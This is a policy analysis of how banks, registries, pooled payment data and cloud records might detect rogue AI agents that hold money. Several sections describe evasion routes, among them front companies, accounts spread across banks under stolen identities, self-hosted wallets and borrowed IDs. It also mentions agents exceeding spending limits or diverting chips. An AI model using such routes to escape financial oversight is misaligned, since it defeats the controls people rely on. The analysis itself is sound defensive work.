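So far the calculation has treated each rogue account separately. A single AI with many accounts gives a monitor more chances to notice it, even if each account is very hard to spot.

If the monitor has an independent 2% chance of flagging each of 50 accounts, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of flagging at least one. If it always flagged either all of the accounts or none, the chance would be 2%.

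A flag is useful only if somebody recognises what it means. If an analyst correctly identified one in four flagged rogue accounts, the chance of identifying at least one of the 50 would fall from 64% to 22%.

Innocent customers with many accounts are also more likely to attract a flag. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a law-abiding company with 50 accounts has a 5% chance of at least one flag. At least one flag is therefore about 13 times more likely in a rogue group of 50 accounts than in an innocent one. Two or more flags are much stronger evidence, because they would occur in 26% of rogue groups but only 0.12% of innocent ones, a ratio of about 220. However, the analyst can use this evidence only if they know that the 50 accounts belong together. If each account is at a different bank, each bank sees at most one flag.

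### Measuring the error rates with test agents

Banks have no known cases of rogue AI, but they can still measure how often a monitor flags legitimate activity and how often it misses rogue AI. They would have to measure these two error rates in different ways.

A bank can measure the false positive rate without any known rogue accounts by running the monitor on its existing customers, assuming that all of them are innocent and counting the flags. In the example only one account in a million is rogue, so the assumption would hardly affect the result. The sample has to include plenty of lawful AI agents, because a monitor that rarely flags people might often flag agents. It also has to be large. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 8 in a million, a bank would need to check about 370,000 innocent accounts without a false alarm.

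To measure sensitivity, researchers could, with everyone's consent, give AI agents real money and accounts at real institutions, have them behave like the four test cases, and count how many the monitor flagged. A few managers at each institution would hold a list of the test accounts so that nobody froze them or reported them to the police. The analysts would not see the list, so they would have to identify the test accounts from their activity.

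The overstepping agent is easy to imitate. Its principal agrees in advance to let it break a written spending limit, and nobody tells the bank which limit. To imitate the ownerless wallet, researchers could keep a spare key and use it only if something went wrong. A front company would need a director who had agreed to approve whatever the agent proposed. Dispersed accounts are harder to imitate because the researchers could not use stolen identities. Volunteers could open accounts in their own names, with the banks' permission, but the test would then leave out the false documents, which are what banks are best at catching.

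A fairly small trial would be informative. If the monitor flagged 90 of 100 test accounts, its true sensitivity for agents of that kind would probably lie between 83% and 94%. If it flagged only two, the range would be 0.6% to 7%, which leaves more doubt because the upper figure is more than ten times the lower. Renting one H100 chip for each of the 100 agents would cost $286,000 a month, though the researchers could use the chips for other work. The trial might also need only a few institutions, since ten firms filed nearly half of all SARs in 2019, according to FinCEN.

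The trial should follow each test account beyond the first alert. Out of 100 accounts, software might flag 90, analysts might dismiss 80 of those as ordinary businesses, and the remaining ten might reach FinCEN as reports of suspected fraud. The sensitivity of the whole system would then be at most 10%, and zero if nobody at FinCEN realised that an AI was involved.

A bank might hesitate to take part because a poor result could draw its regulator's attention. Court has asked FinCEN or the Treasury to consider publishing testing standards for new monitoring tools, so that banks know how the government will judge them and are not penalized for trying them. He had ordinary money laundering in mind, but such standards could include trials with test agents.

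The method's main weakness is that test agents do only what their designers thought of. An AI that had really escaped might earn money in a way nobody had tested, so the measured sensitivity would more likely be too high than too low.

### When a mostly false list is worth reading

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. Doctors and airport security staff screen many people to find one problem because missing it would do serious harm. Whether the same reasoning justifies financial monitoring depends on the burden each alert imposes and the loss a true alert prevents.

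Let *P* be the precision, *r* the chance that an analyst recognises a true case and somebody stops it in time, *V* the average loss this prevents, and *C* the cost of reviewing one alert. Reviewing alerts breaks even when

P × r × V = C

so the loss prevented must be at least C / (P × r). The next table uses the precision from the first example, one in about 1,100, and three estimates of the cost. FinCEN's totals imply that an hour of case review cost about $49 in 2019, which makes a 20-minute review $16 and 21.41 hours of work about $1,050. The middle figure divides the $2.4 billion that the 19 banks spent on compliance by their 16 million alerts.

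| Cost of one alert | Break-even loss if every true case is recognised and stopped | Break-even loss if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | $18,000 | $180,000 |
| $150 | $167,000 | $1.7 million |
| $1,050 | $1.2 million | $12 million |

These sums are small compared with the damage people worry rogue AI could cause. If most rogue AIs did little harm but one in a thousand caused $10 billion of damage, stopping one at random would prevent an average loss of $10 million, more than every figure in the table except the last.

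The calculation leaves out the cost to innocent customers. If each false alert cost the customer an average of $500 in delays, lost sales or closed accounts, that would add about $560,000 to the cost of every true alert, more than the staff cost in the first two rows. A review that the customer never noticed would add no such cost.

A more basic objection is that *V* and the number of rogue accounts are both guesses, and a large enough guess at *V* can justify any expense. If there were no rogue AIs, reviewing 100,000 alerts at $150 each would waste $15 million a year. The same staff could have worked on crimes known to exist. In fiscal 2025, a FinCEN programme that helps fraud victims recover stolen money returned $95.5 million from 392 referrals, an average of about $244,000 each.

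A cheaper option is to rank the accounts from most to least suspicious and have a small team review the top of the list. Five people working at the banks' average pace could review about 5,700 accounts a year, at a cost of $855,000. Even if they picked from the 100,000 alerts at random, they could expect to review about five rogue accounts, and any ranking better than chance would raise that number. Keeping the team small would limit how much money the public or the banks lost if the threat never appeared. If the team found and stopped one rogue AI every three years, it would need to prevent about $2.6 million in losses each time to break even.

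## Registering legitimate agents so that others stand out

A register of lawful agents would reduce the number of accounts a monitor has to search. In the example of 100 million agent accounts, 100 of them rogue, nearly all the alerts were for lawful agents. A bank that knew which agents were lawful could skip most of those accounts.

### Denton's proposal

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* makes the fullest case for controlling agents through payment systems. Denton, who works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, published the post in September 2025 on Bank Underground, a blog for Bank staff. It gives his own views, not the Bank's.

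Denton argues that governments can oversee the training of powerful models by tracking advanced chips, which are easy to count and detect and come from a few companies that can refuse a buyer. Such controls do less about models that are already trained, which can become much more capable simply by getting tools, such as a web browser. Denton treats money as one of these tools. An AI with money could pay for advertising, for computing power to copy itself, or for people to do work it cannot do. He notes that in 2023 GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA.

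Payments, he argues, have the same four properties as chips. They are measurable. They are concentrated, because most of them pass through a limited number of banks, card networks and messaging systems. They are detectable, because those firms can see them, and excludable, because the same firms can block them. Governments already rely on this to enforce sanctions and money-laundering law. Enforcement need not be perfect, in Denton's view, so long as it makes unwanted activity difficult enough. He lists five tools:

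- mandatory registration of wallets that agents control;
- stronger management of the APIs through which agents reach payment services;
- limits on what an agent's wallet may pay for, or on the number or value of its payments;
- a way to flag unusual payments by agents and pass them up for review;
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

The result would be a two-tier financial system in which people kept their present freedom and agents had less. Denton calls the approach "reversible unhobbling". Agents would get access to money, but the authorities could revoke that access, or relax the rules if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated. He leaves open who would be in charge. A central bank might hold the emergency powers while a consumer regulator oversaw the register, or a new authority might do both.

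But the four properties are properties of payments, not agents. A bank can see and block a transfer even if it cannot tell that an agent made it, so the other four tools depend heavily on the first. Denton also writes that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. That seems too strong, since the ROME agent diverted its developer's chips without paying anyone.

### Where the ideas come from

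Denton builds on several papers by Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three measures that could help outsiders learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers attached to an agent's actions, real-time monitoring, and logs for later investigation. With real-time monitoring, the company that runs an agent for its users could pause a payment above a certain amount until the user confirmed it.

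The same paper proposes that banks and other services do some of the enforcement. A bank could restrict agents that lacked an identifier from a trusted provider, which would give providers a reason to issue identifiers. Chan and colleagues also mention a precedent from American derivatives markets, where the regulator collects the identities of large traders to add up their activity across accounts and brokers. A similar rule for agents might help track activity spread across accounts, but only if the identities were genuine.

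*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what an identifier might contain. It would refer to one instance of an AI system, roughly a single chat session, rather than to a model that millions of people use. It could link to past incidents and to any instances it had created, so an investigator who found one of forty agents could trace the agent that started them all. To be trustworthy, the ID would have to withstand attempts to alter it in transit, forge it, or attach it to someone else's agent.

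Their recommendation is more cautious than Denton's. They want limited experiments in which a bank might ask for an ID before a large transaction and slow down agents that have none. But they think agents without IDs should still have access. Checking only large transactions could also miss the $2,860 a month it takes to rent one H100 chip.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the paper Denton draws on for his five tools, distinguishes identity binding from certification. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to a driver. Certification provides assurance about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use. The owner's name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it in an investigation, as internet providers do with their customers' details. The paper also proposes separate channels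 for agents, which a payment service could close in an emergency without shutting out people.

Much of this remains to be built. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents is less mature.

### "Know your agent" checks

The payments industry calls the identity part of these proposals "know your agent". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes it as the equivalent of customer due diligence for agents. It establishes which agent is acting, for which principal and with what authority, in a form the other party can verify immediately.

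Gong divides it into five checks: who operates the agent and is legally responsible for it (identity), what it can do (capability), what it is allowed to do (authority), what led to a particular action (provenance), and who can stop it or put things right (recourse). Capability and authority are separate because an agent that can trade shares may not be permitted to. The checks would also have to continue after registration, since a new model or tool can change an agent's behaviour while its permissions stay the same.

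*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Visa, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit Kinexys and the business-payments firms BILL and Billtrust were still piloting such controls. But both big card networks already require registration for their own agent products. Visa says a company that wants its agent to use Visa Intelligent Commerce must supply its legal name, website, location and contact address, along with a tax or business number or details of its arrangement with a card-processing bank. It must also register in the Visa Agent Registry Service. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the agent then signs its requests cryptographically, and merchants check the signature against the agent's public key. In June 2026 Visa added a directory of agents and merchants it has verified, which it announced together with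 new data on who is making each payment (Visa, 2026).

Visa's requirements apply to the business that offers the agent. A larger firm can enrol smaller agent companies under its own credentials. The cardholder's bank knows who the user is, but the required company details don't describe the individual agent instance that Chan's group had in mind.

In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, Fourez (2025) writes that Mastercard registers and verifies agents before letting them pay, and gives them tokens that show everyone in the transaction that an agent is involved. The merchant can also receive the contents of the basket, the spending limit and how long the user's instruction is valid. Mastercard (2026) has since extended the approach to payments between machines, including those in stablecoins.

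The stablecoin scheme x402 works quite differently, because an agent needs only a wallet with money in it.

| Check | Visa and Mastercard agent products | x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A registered agent or provider, and a user whom a bank has identified | A wallet address |
| Capability | Visa's required company details do not include the AI model | No information |
| Authority | Instructions or limits that the user has approved | Any limits set inside the wallet, which the seller may not see |
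| Provenance | A signed request and a record of the instruction | A signed payment |
| Recourse | Card disputes, and the network can stop accepting the agent | No way to reverse a completed payment |

Other projects try to supply the missing identity. One is the Ethereum registry, though most of its entries may not be working agents. Another is AgentKit, from the identity project World and the exchange Coinbase. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes AgentKit as an identity layer for "human-backed agents". An agent can pay through x402 without using either the registry or AgentKit.

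### Government plans

No government appears to have required agents or their wallets to be registered. Britain is probably the closest to doing so. In July 2026 the Treasury asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability still suit payments that AI agents start or manage (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Firms had until 6 October to reply (Linklaters). In a separate plan, the Treasury called a "trust framework" for agent payments a "high" priority, according to Pinsent Masons.

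The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British payment firms, plans a more detailed framework. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that it would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, which overlap heavily with Gong's checks. In November the FCA told firms that some agent products may need its authorisation before launch, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Authorising the company that sells an agent would not, however, register every wallet the agent uses.

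A register could also help with a problem in British law. A customer can consent to payments in advance, but RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* points out that it is unclear how far this consent extends. For example, a small business might let an agent settle invoices, and a fraudster might hide new bank details in one of them. It would be easier to decide whether the owner had consented to that payment if the agent's registration stated whether it could choose new payees.

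American work is at an earlier stage. AI agents came up before US lawmakers alongside stablecoins on 2 September 2026, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) summed up the issue as a question of who sent an agent and who is responsible for the money it moves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on identity and authorisation for agents, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*.

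### What a register would do to the false alarms

Suppose 95% of the lawful agent accounts in the base example register and none of the rogue ones do. About 5 million lawful accounts then remain unregistered, along with the 100 rogue ones. The base rate of rogue accounts in this unregistered group is about 1 in 50,000, twenty times the original 1 in a million.

If registering legitimate agents reduced the innocent accounts to be monitored from 100 million to 5 million, and 100 rogue accounts remained among them, a monitor that flags 90% of rogue accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones would raise 90 true alerts and 5,000 false ones. One alert in 57 would be true, compared with one in 1,100 without the register. For one alert in ten to be true, the monitor could raise only 810 false alerts. That allows a false positive rate of 162 in a million (about 0.016%) with the register, compared with about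 8 in a million without it. The monitor's 0.1% rate would still be about six times too high, but without the register it would be more than 120 times too high.

More generally, if a share *c* of lawful accounts and a share *h* of rogue accounts register, the base rate *b* among the unregistered accounts becomes approximately

b × (1 − h) / (1 − c)

The gain therefore depends on the difference between the two shares. If 95% of rogue accounts registered too, the base rate outside the register would be 1 in a million again. The next table shows how the results change under different assumptions. The monitor ignores registered accounts and is the same in every row except the sixth.

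| Assumption | Innocent accounts screened | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of lawful and no rogue accounts register | 5 million | 90 | 5,000 | 1 in 57 |
| 99% of lawful accounts register | 1 million | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 80% of lawful accounts register | 20 million | 90 | 20,000 | 1 in 220 |
| Half of the rogue accounts register | 5 million | 45 | 5,000 | 1 in 110 |
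| 95% of the rogue accounts register | 5 million | 4 or 5 | 5,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| The monitor flags 0.5% of unregistered lawful accounts | 5 million | 90 | 25,000 | 1 in 280 |
| The bank mistakes 10 million people's accounts for agents' | 15 million | 90 | 15,000 | 1 in 170 |

Raising registration among lawful users from 95% to 99% removes four in five of the remaining false alerts, but these additional users are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

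### Rogue agents inside the register

The assumption that no rogue AI registers is reasonable for only some of the four test cases. An overstepping agent would normally be registered already, because it has a lawful principal and may run on a well-known product. In a mild example from Denton, a *Washington Post* journalist found that his OpenAI agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm. A register entry alone would have shown only that the agent was legitimate, but a recorded limit of $20 could have stopped the purchase. For overstepping agents, the useful part of registration is the record of what the agent may do, and the bank or card network has to check payments against it.

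A rogue AI's front company could register with accurate details, because it has a legal name, a tax number and a website. Its director could approve any spending limits the AI suggested. Registration would then make the company look safer.

An AI that had spread its money across bank accounts under false identities might use those identities to register as well, or might pose as forty people who have no agents. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lend their IDs, although some may hesitate because a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. Someone could also use an ID to buy goods and then pass them on, much as adults buy alcohol for minors.

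The assumption that rogue agents will be unregistered fits ownerless wallets best, since nobody can supply a company name or answer for them. But if an operator registered a wallet and later abandoned it, the wallet might stay registered after the operator lost control of it. Letting registrations lapse unless a person renews them every few months would remove some of these wallets from the registry. At renewal, the principal could also briefly pause the agent to show that they can still stop it.

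A careless registrar could make rogue agents harder to find. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did not check them at all, and a 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Chan and colleagues cite the case as a warning about certificates for agents. If rogue agents sought registration more eagerly than lawful ones, *h* would exceed *c*, and a bank that skipped registered accounts would be searching the wrong group.

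### Lawful agents outside the register

Some people will run agents without declaring them. They may object to losing privacy, run a model on their own computer with no company to register it, or just have given an assistant their saved card number. These agents will probably look less ordinary than registered ones, because more of them will use home-made software and run at odd hours, so a monitor may flag them more often. If its false positive rate among them were 0.5%, most of the benefit of registration would disappear, as the table shows.

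A bank also has no list of unregistered agents, only a list of registered ones and a much larger number of accounts it knows nothing about, most of which belong to people. If people held a billion accounts and detection software mistook 1% of them for agents' accounts, the bank would have to screen 10 million innocent accounts in addition to the 5 million. Wang and colleagues' test of such detection could not rule out an error rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, the bank would be screening 35 million accounts, and the base rate would be only about three times as high as without a register.

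Incentives could bring in more of these users. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents that use the proper channel faster service and looser limits on their requests. In the earlier paper on visibility, they point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites, as a model for people who run their own agents. Requiring registration would raise the numbers faster, but it would do more harm to lawful users who were refused service.

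It may also be possible to trace an agent without a register. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that an authority place a "canary", a distinctive piece of text or meaning, in material the agent reads, so that the company supplying the agent can find the canary and identify the user. In tests on real agents that were not trying to avoid detection, the method was nearly perfect. It requires an agent already under suspicion and a supplier that can look for the canary, so it would not work on an AI running its own copy of a model on a rented server.

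### Wallets outside the regulated system

An AI that cannot register could avoid the firms that require registration. If 50 of the 100 rogue accounts moved to self-hosted wallets, the effect on the banks' alerts would be the same as if those 50 had registered. One alert in 110 would be true, and the monitor could not find the 50 that moved.

Denton anticipates this and replies that most meaningful economic activity, including hiring and procurement, still depends on regulated finance, so an AI with cryptocurrency will eventually need a service that converts between cryptocurrency and conventional currency. He adds that complex networks tend to produce large intermediaries whatever their purpose, and expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become points of control even in decentralised finance. FATF's finding that a few large services dominate decentralised finance supports his view. He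 accepts that cryptocurrency could become more decentralised, in which case regulators might need new tools, such as compliance rules written into smart contracts.

His reply is more convincing about blocking an AI's money than about finding the AI. If a hosting company accepts stablecoins for a server, the AI never uses an off-ramp. The hosting company uses one when it sells the coins to pay its electricity bill, and the exchange sees a legitimate business with many customers. A stablecoin issuer is better placed because it can freeze coins directly in a self-hosted wallet, but it would first need to learn which address to freeze.

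## Pooling data across institutions

An AI that spreads its money across many banks is hard to find because each bank sees only its own customers. Suppose an AI runs ten accounts at ten banks under ten stolen names. Each account receives about $2,400 a month for freelance work and pays $2,290 to the same hosting company. Together the payments cover the $22,900 monthly rent for a server with eight H100 chips. When one account runs short, another sends it a few hundred dollars.

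Each bank sees a freelancer who rents some computing power and occasionally exchanges money with someone at another bank. An analyst with all ten banks' records would notice that the same device logs in to every account, and that ten people with no apparent connection keep sending one another money. Nine transfers are enough to link ten accounts into one group, but each bank would see fewer than two of them on average.

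Different institutions also hold different types of evidence. Banks know which devices their customers use, while the operator of the interbank payment system sees the transfers but not the devices.

The table compares five arrangements. Banks have set up three of them, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has tested the other two in simulations.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | What starts the sharing |
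|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b), United States | Banks see whatever other banks choose to tell them | A bank suspects money laundering or terrorist financing |
| COSMIC, Singapore | Member banks see information about particular customers | A customer shows several red flags |
| TMNL, Netherlands | A joint company screens payments between its member banks | No suspicion needed |
| Payment-system analysis | The operator sees limited data on every payment and sends banks risk scores | No suspicion needed |
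| Joint computation | Banks share encrypted or altered records, or only what a model has learned from them | No suspicion needed |

### Sharing that starts with a suspicion

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks share information about people they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from lawsuits if they follow its rules. A bank must first notify FinCEN that it intends to take part. It can then choose whether to request information and whether to answer requests from other banks. Bank of Cyprus' *EU Article 75* contrasts this broad market approach with Singapore's state-led one.

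The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC, a platform for sharing information on customers, in April 2024 with six banks. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Launches COSMIC Platform for FIs to Share Information on Customers*, it started with three risks in commercial banking: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons proliferation. The Paypers' *MAS to launch an information sharing platform for banks in Singapore* described two thresholds in the plan. A bank can ask other banks about a customer or transaction if the customer crosses the lower threshold, and should volunteer what it knows if the customer crosses the higher one. MAS tells the banks privately what the thresholds are.

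Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that, according to MAS, live use of COSMIC has helped banks identify suspicious networks, report more suspicious transactions and close a significant number of accounts. There seem to be no published figures, so it is unclear how many of these cases the banks would have found anyway. MAS plans to add more banks and more types of risk over the next two years.

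Neither scheme would help much with the ten accounts. Personal accounts fall outside COSMIC's first three risks, but the bigger problem is that a bank has to be suspicious first. If each bank had an independent 2% chance of flagging its account in a given month, the chance that at least one did would be 18%. That bank could ask the others about its customer, but none of them would have a customer of that name. It could learn more by asking about the people who had exchanged money with him. But those people would also look like ordinary customers to their banks, which would need a red flag of their own before they could ask about the next account in the chain. The chance that two or more of the ten banks raised a flag in the same month would be only 1.6%.

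### The Dutch monitor and EU law

Five Dutch banks formally established Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020 to look for unusual payments between them, starting with corporate clients, according to *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020). TMNL did not need a prior suspicion to examine payments. Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking’s transaction monitoring utility gets green light* put the banks' combined traffic at 9.8 billion payments a year. If such a monitor covered personal customers and all ten banks in the example belonged to it, it could examine every transfer between the ten accounts.

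*Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O’Donoghue, 2024) reported that the banks decided in 2024 to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation. The same regulation gives banks a new right to form partnerships to share information from 10 July 2027, but Article 75 (EUR-Lex) limits this sharing to three groups of customers: those whose behaviour fits a higher risk identified in an official EU or national risk assessment, those in situations that the regulation lists, and those about whom a bank needs more information to decide whether they are higher-risk.

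The third group leaves the most room for sharing data, since a bank that was unsure about a freelancer could ask its partners. But the bank would need a reason to be unsure, and TMNL's advantage was that it could find customers no bank had doubted. *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*, by the Dutch law firm Loyens & Loeff, notes that a joint facility remains possible within the new limits.

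The regulation lets banks that become suspicious through a partnership choose one bank to file a single report for all of them. The financial intelligence unit would then receive one report showing ten linked accounts instead of ten reports about apparently unrelated people.

It is still unclear how strictly supervisors will interpret Article 75. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, is writing guidelines with the European Data Protection Board and plans to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027 (AMLA, 2026).

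The Monetary Authority of Singapore will begin a study in early 2027 for an industry-wide AI system that detects scams across banks, according to Zaidi (2026), in *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks*. The government announced it alongside a plan for safe payments by AI agents (Chiang (2026), in *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*), so the same officials may consider both.

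### Project Aurora

The best evidence on how much pooling helps comes from two BIS experiments that used synthetic data (artificial records designed to resemble real ones).

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, with accounts at 29 financial institutions. The researchers planted two kinds of money laundering in the data, one that passes money through layers of accounts and one that splits it into sums too small to trigger a report. They then compared the fixed rules that many banks use with machine-learning models given more or less of the payment data.

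They also tested ways to protect the data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting them. The researchers hoped to encrypt everything this way, but the encrypted files were too large to handle, so they encrypted only the details that identify people and added random noise to the rest. In federated learning, a different method, each bank trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model.

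| Method | Money launderers found | Fewer false positives than rules at single banks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules at single banks | Up to 25% | – |
| Best model at single banks | More than twice as many as the rules | About 40% |
| Protected data pooled in each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Protected data pooled across borders | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools that also train a shared model | 70% | Over 75% |
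| Banks that share only model changes | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

The 80% reduction in false positives comes from both better software and more data. A single bank could get half of that reduction by replacing its rules with a model. Cross-border pooling would then cut the remaining false positives by about two thirds.

Federated learning, which exposes the least data, reduced false positives no more than a good model at a single bank did. It helped banks recognise their own suspicious customers but often missed the links between launderers at different banks. Those links are the main evidence in the ten-account example.

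### Project Hertha

*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested what the operator of a national payment system could add. It used synthetic data imitating a year of British retail payments, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. The data contained 2,000 hidden money-laundering schemes of ten types. The banks could see everything about their own customers, while the operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and recipient.

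Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest, so a model that found more illicit accounts also raised fewer false alarms. The researchers trained the models on seven types of scheme and held back three to test them on unfamiliar schemes.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar schemes | 52% | 48% | 57% |
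| New schemes | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

With the payment system's help, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts overall and 26% more in new schemes. If 1% of the accounts in the test were illicit, as in the training data, the share of flags that were false fell from 56% to 51%. Encouragingly, the improvement was largest for schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and accuracy doubled for some of them.

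The result for new schemes is harder to apply to AI. All three new schemes were still money laundering, and one had the same basic shape as a scheme in the training data. An AI that earns money honestly and pays its rent has little need to launder anything. The ten accounts send each other small sums when one runs short, and these transfers might look more like friends helping each other than like any of Hertha's schemes.

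There are no confirmed cases of rogue AI, so a detector can't be trained on labelled examples of it. The Hertha team tested a model that used no labelled examples and looked for unusual accounts instead. It found 6% of the illicit accounts, and 92% to 95% of its flags were false. Training on money laundering cases in the hope that some of the patterns carry over would probably work better, but nobody has tested that on accounts run by AI agents.

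### What the simulations leave unproved

The FCA's *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* explains that researchers use synthetic data partly because law and privacy often prevent them from sharing real records. But models can find only the patterns that somebody put in the data. In both BIS projects, those criminal patterns came from experts and published reports, so the experiments show that pooling helps to find known schemes.

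Several simplifications in Aurora and Hertha also limit how well their results apply to AI. No laundering scheme in Aurora lasted more than 14 days, while an AI might use the same accounts for years. Aurora's records were complete and in a standard format, but records from 29 real institutions would not be. Hertha had no company accounts, so it provides no evidence about front companies.

Illicit accounts were also far more common in Hertha than rogue AI would be. Flagging the riskiest 1% of 100 million agent accounts would produce a million alerts. If 100 of the accounts were rogue and the monitor caught 41% of them, the rate Hertha's best arrangement achieved on new schemes, about one alert in 24,000 would identify a rogue account.

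The Aurora researchers recommended large pilots with real data, run alongside banks' existing systems. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2* aims to move toward such pilots.

### The privacy objection

Monitoring that doesn't start from a suspicion has to examine everyone's payments, and payments can reveal a person's illnesses, religion and politics. Someone who accepts that their bank knows these things may still object to an organisation that combines the bank's records with those of every other bank.

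The Aurora report also warns that organised criminals, hostile states and dishonest insiders might try to break into a central pool or corrupt its data. If banks trust one another's warnings too readily, a single mistake could lead them to close all of an innocent customer's accounts.

Supporters of pooling reply that a monitor doesn't need to know people's names. Hertha's payment operator used very little information, all of which payment systems already store. But coded data are not anonymous, because anyone with the key can turn the codes back into names, and a bank must eventually do so for an alert to be useful. Aurora adds that an attacker might reconstruct private records from the model changes that banks share in federated learning. Using less data also makes detection harder. Hertha's operator could not have seen that one device was logging in to all ten accounts.

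Another reply is that the law can restrain how banks use what they learn. Under Article 75, banks must log every exchange and assess the data-protection risks before they process personal data. They must also assess another bank's information themselves before turning a customer away because of it, which should stop some mistakes from spreading.

Bruna Szego, who chairs AMLA, has argued that fighting financial crime and protecting personal data are complementary priorities, in reply to an open letter from GCFFC, a coalition against financial crime. Encryption and access limits can serve both aims, but the end of TMNL suggests that they conflict over whom to monitor, which matters most here. Finding accounts that look innocent one at a time requires monitoring every customer, not just the higher-risk ones. That is easier to justify for money laundering, which certainly happens on a large scale,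 than for rogue AI accounts that may not exist yet.

### Starting from one known account

A less intrusive method would start from a single account that the AI's developer or a victim of identity theft had reported. The payment system's operator could then follow the small transfers from that account to the other nine without scoring the rest of the public. The Hertha researchers suggest testing this kind of tracing in further experiments, and analysts already use it on linked wallets on public blockchains.

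Tracing would also make an occasional alert at one bank more useful. If each bank's 2% monthly chance of flagging its account were independent from month to month, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of the ten did so within a year. Investigators could then follow the transfers from that account to the other nine.

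## Combining payment data with purchases of computing power

In the ten-account example, the hosting company was better placed than any of the banks to notice something unusual, because it saw ten people paying for a single server. Each bank saw only a freelancer spending $2,290 on computing.

Computing power is the purchase most likely to reveal a rogue AI, because an AI needs hardware to run, whereas it can do without staff, advertising or an office. If it runs on its own copy of its weights, it has to keep paying for chips for as long as it operates, and pay more to run more copies.

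An agent can also use a model hosted by an AI company. It then needs only a cheap ordinary server and an account with the company, which runs the model on its own chips. Each agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial used about $130 of hosted models a day. To detect such an agent, monitors would look for purchases of model access.

### Who holds the records

| Record | Holder | What it can show | What is missing |
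|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | Cloud company | Type of chip, hours of use, the card or account that paid | Where the customer's money came from |
| Cloud customer file and logins | Cloud company or reseller | The name given, internet addresses, times of use | Whether the name is genuine, if nobody checked |
| Model-service account | AI company | Number of requests, often their content | What the agent does elsewhere |
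| Domain registration | Domain registrar | Contact details, date, payment method | What computing power the buyer uses |
| Chip sale | Manufacturer or distributor | Buyer and delivery address | Who uses the chips afterwards |
| Account statement | Bank | Income, and payments to all these sellers | What the customer bought |

A bank that sees $2,860 go to a cloud company cannot tell whether its customer has rented an H100 chip or is hosting an online shop. The cloud company can, but it doesn't know whether the money came from wages, donations or fraud.

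Cloud companies can learn a good deal about how customers use their chips without reading the customers' data, according to Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They charge for chips by the hour, so they can work out from the bill how much computation a customer used. The type of chips and the way they are networked also give some idea of whether the customer is training a model or running one. For anything more specific, providers mostly have to rely on what the customer tells them. Some sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see what the chips are doing.

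Chip sales are harder to interpret because the buyer may be a company with obscure owners. In *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) used corporate records to trace a web of companies connecting a major Nvidia customer to past Chinese state investment. If it takes a journalist's investigation to establish who is behind such a large customer, a seller is unlikely to check who owns a firm that buys eight chips.

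### Proposals for customer checks

In 2023, when American cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced chips, Egan and Heim proposed rules modelled on those for banks. A provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors, along with the date of birth, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner. It would check these against government registries, ask what the chips were for, and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. If the customer rented the chips to others, the provider might have to investigate those users too.

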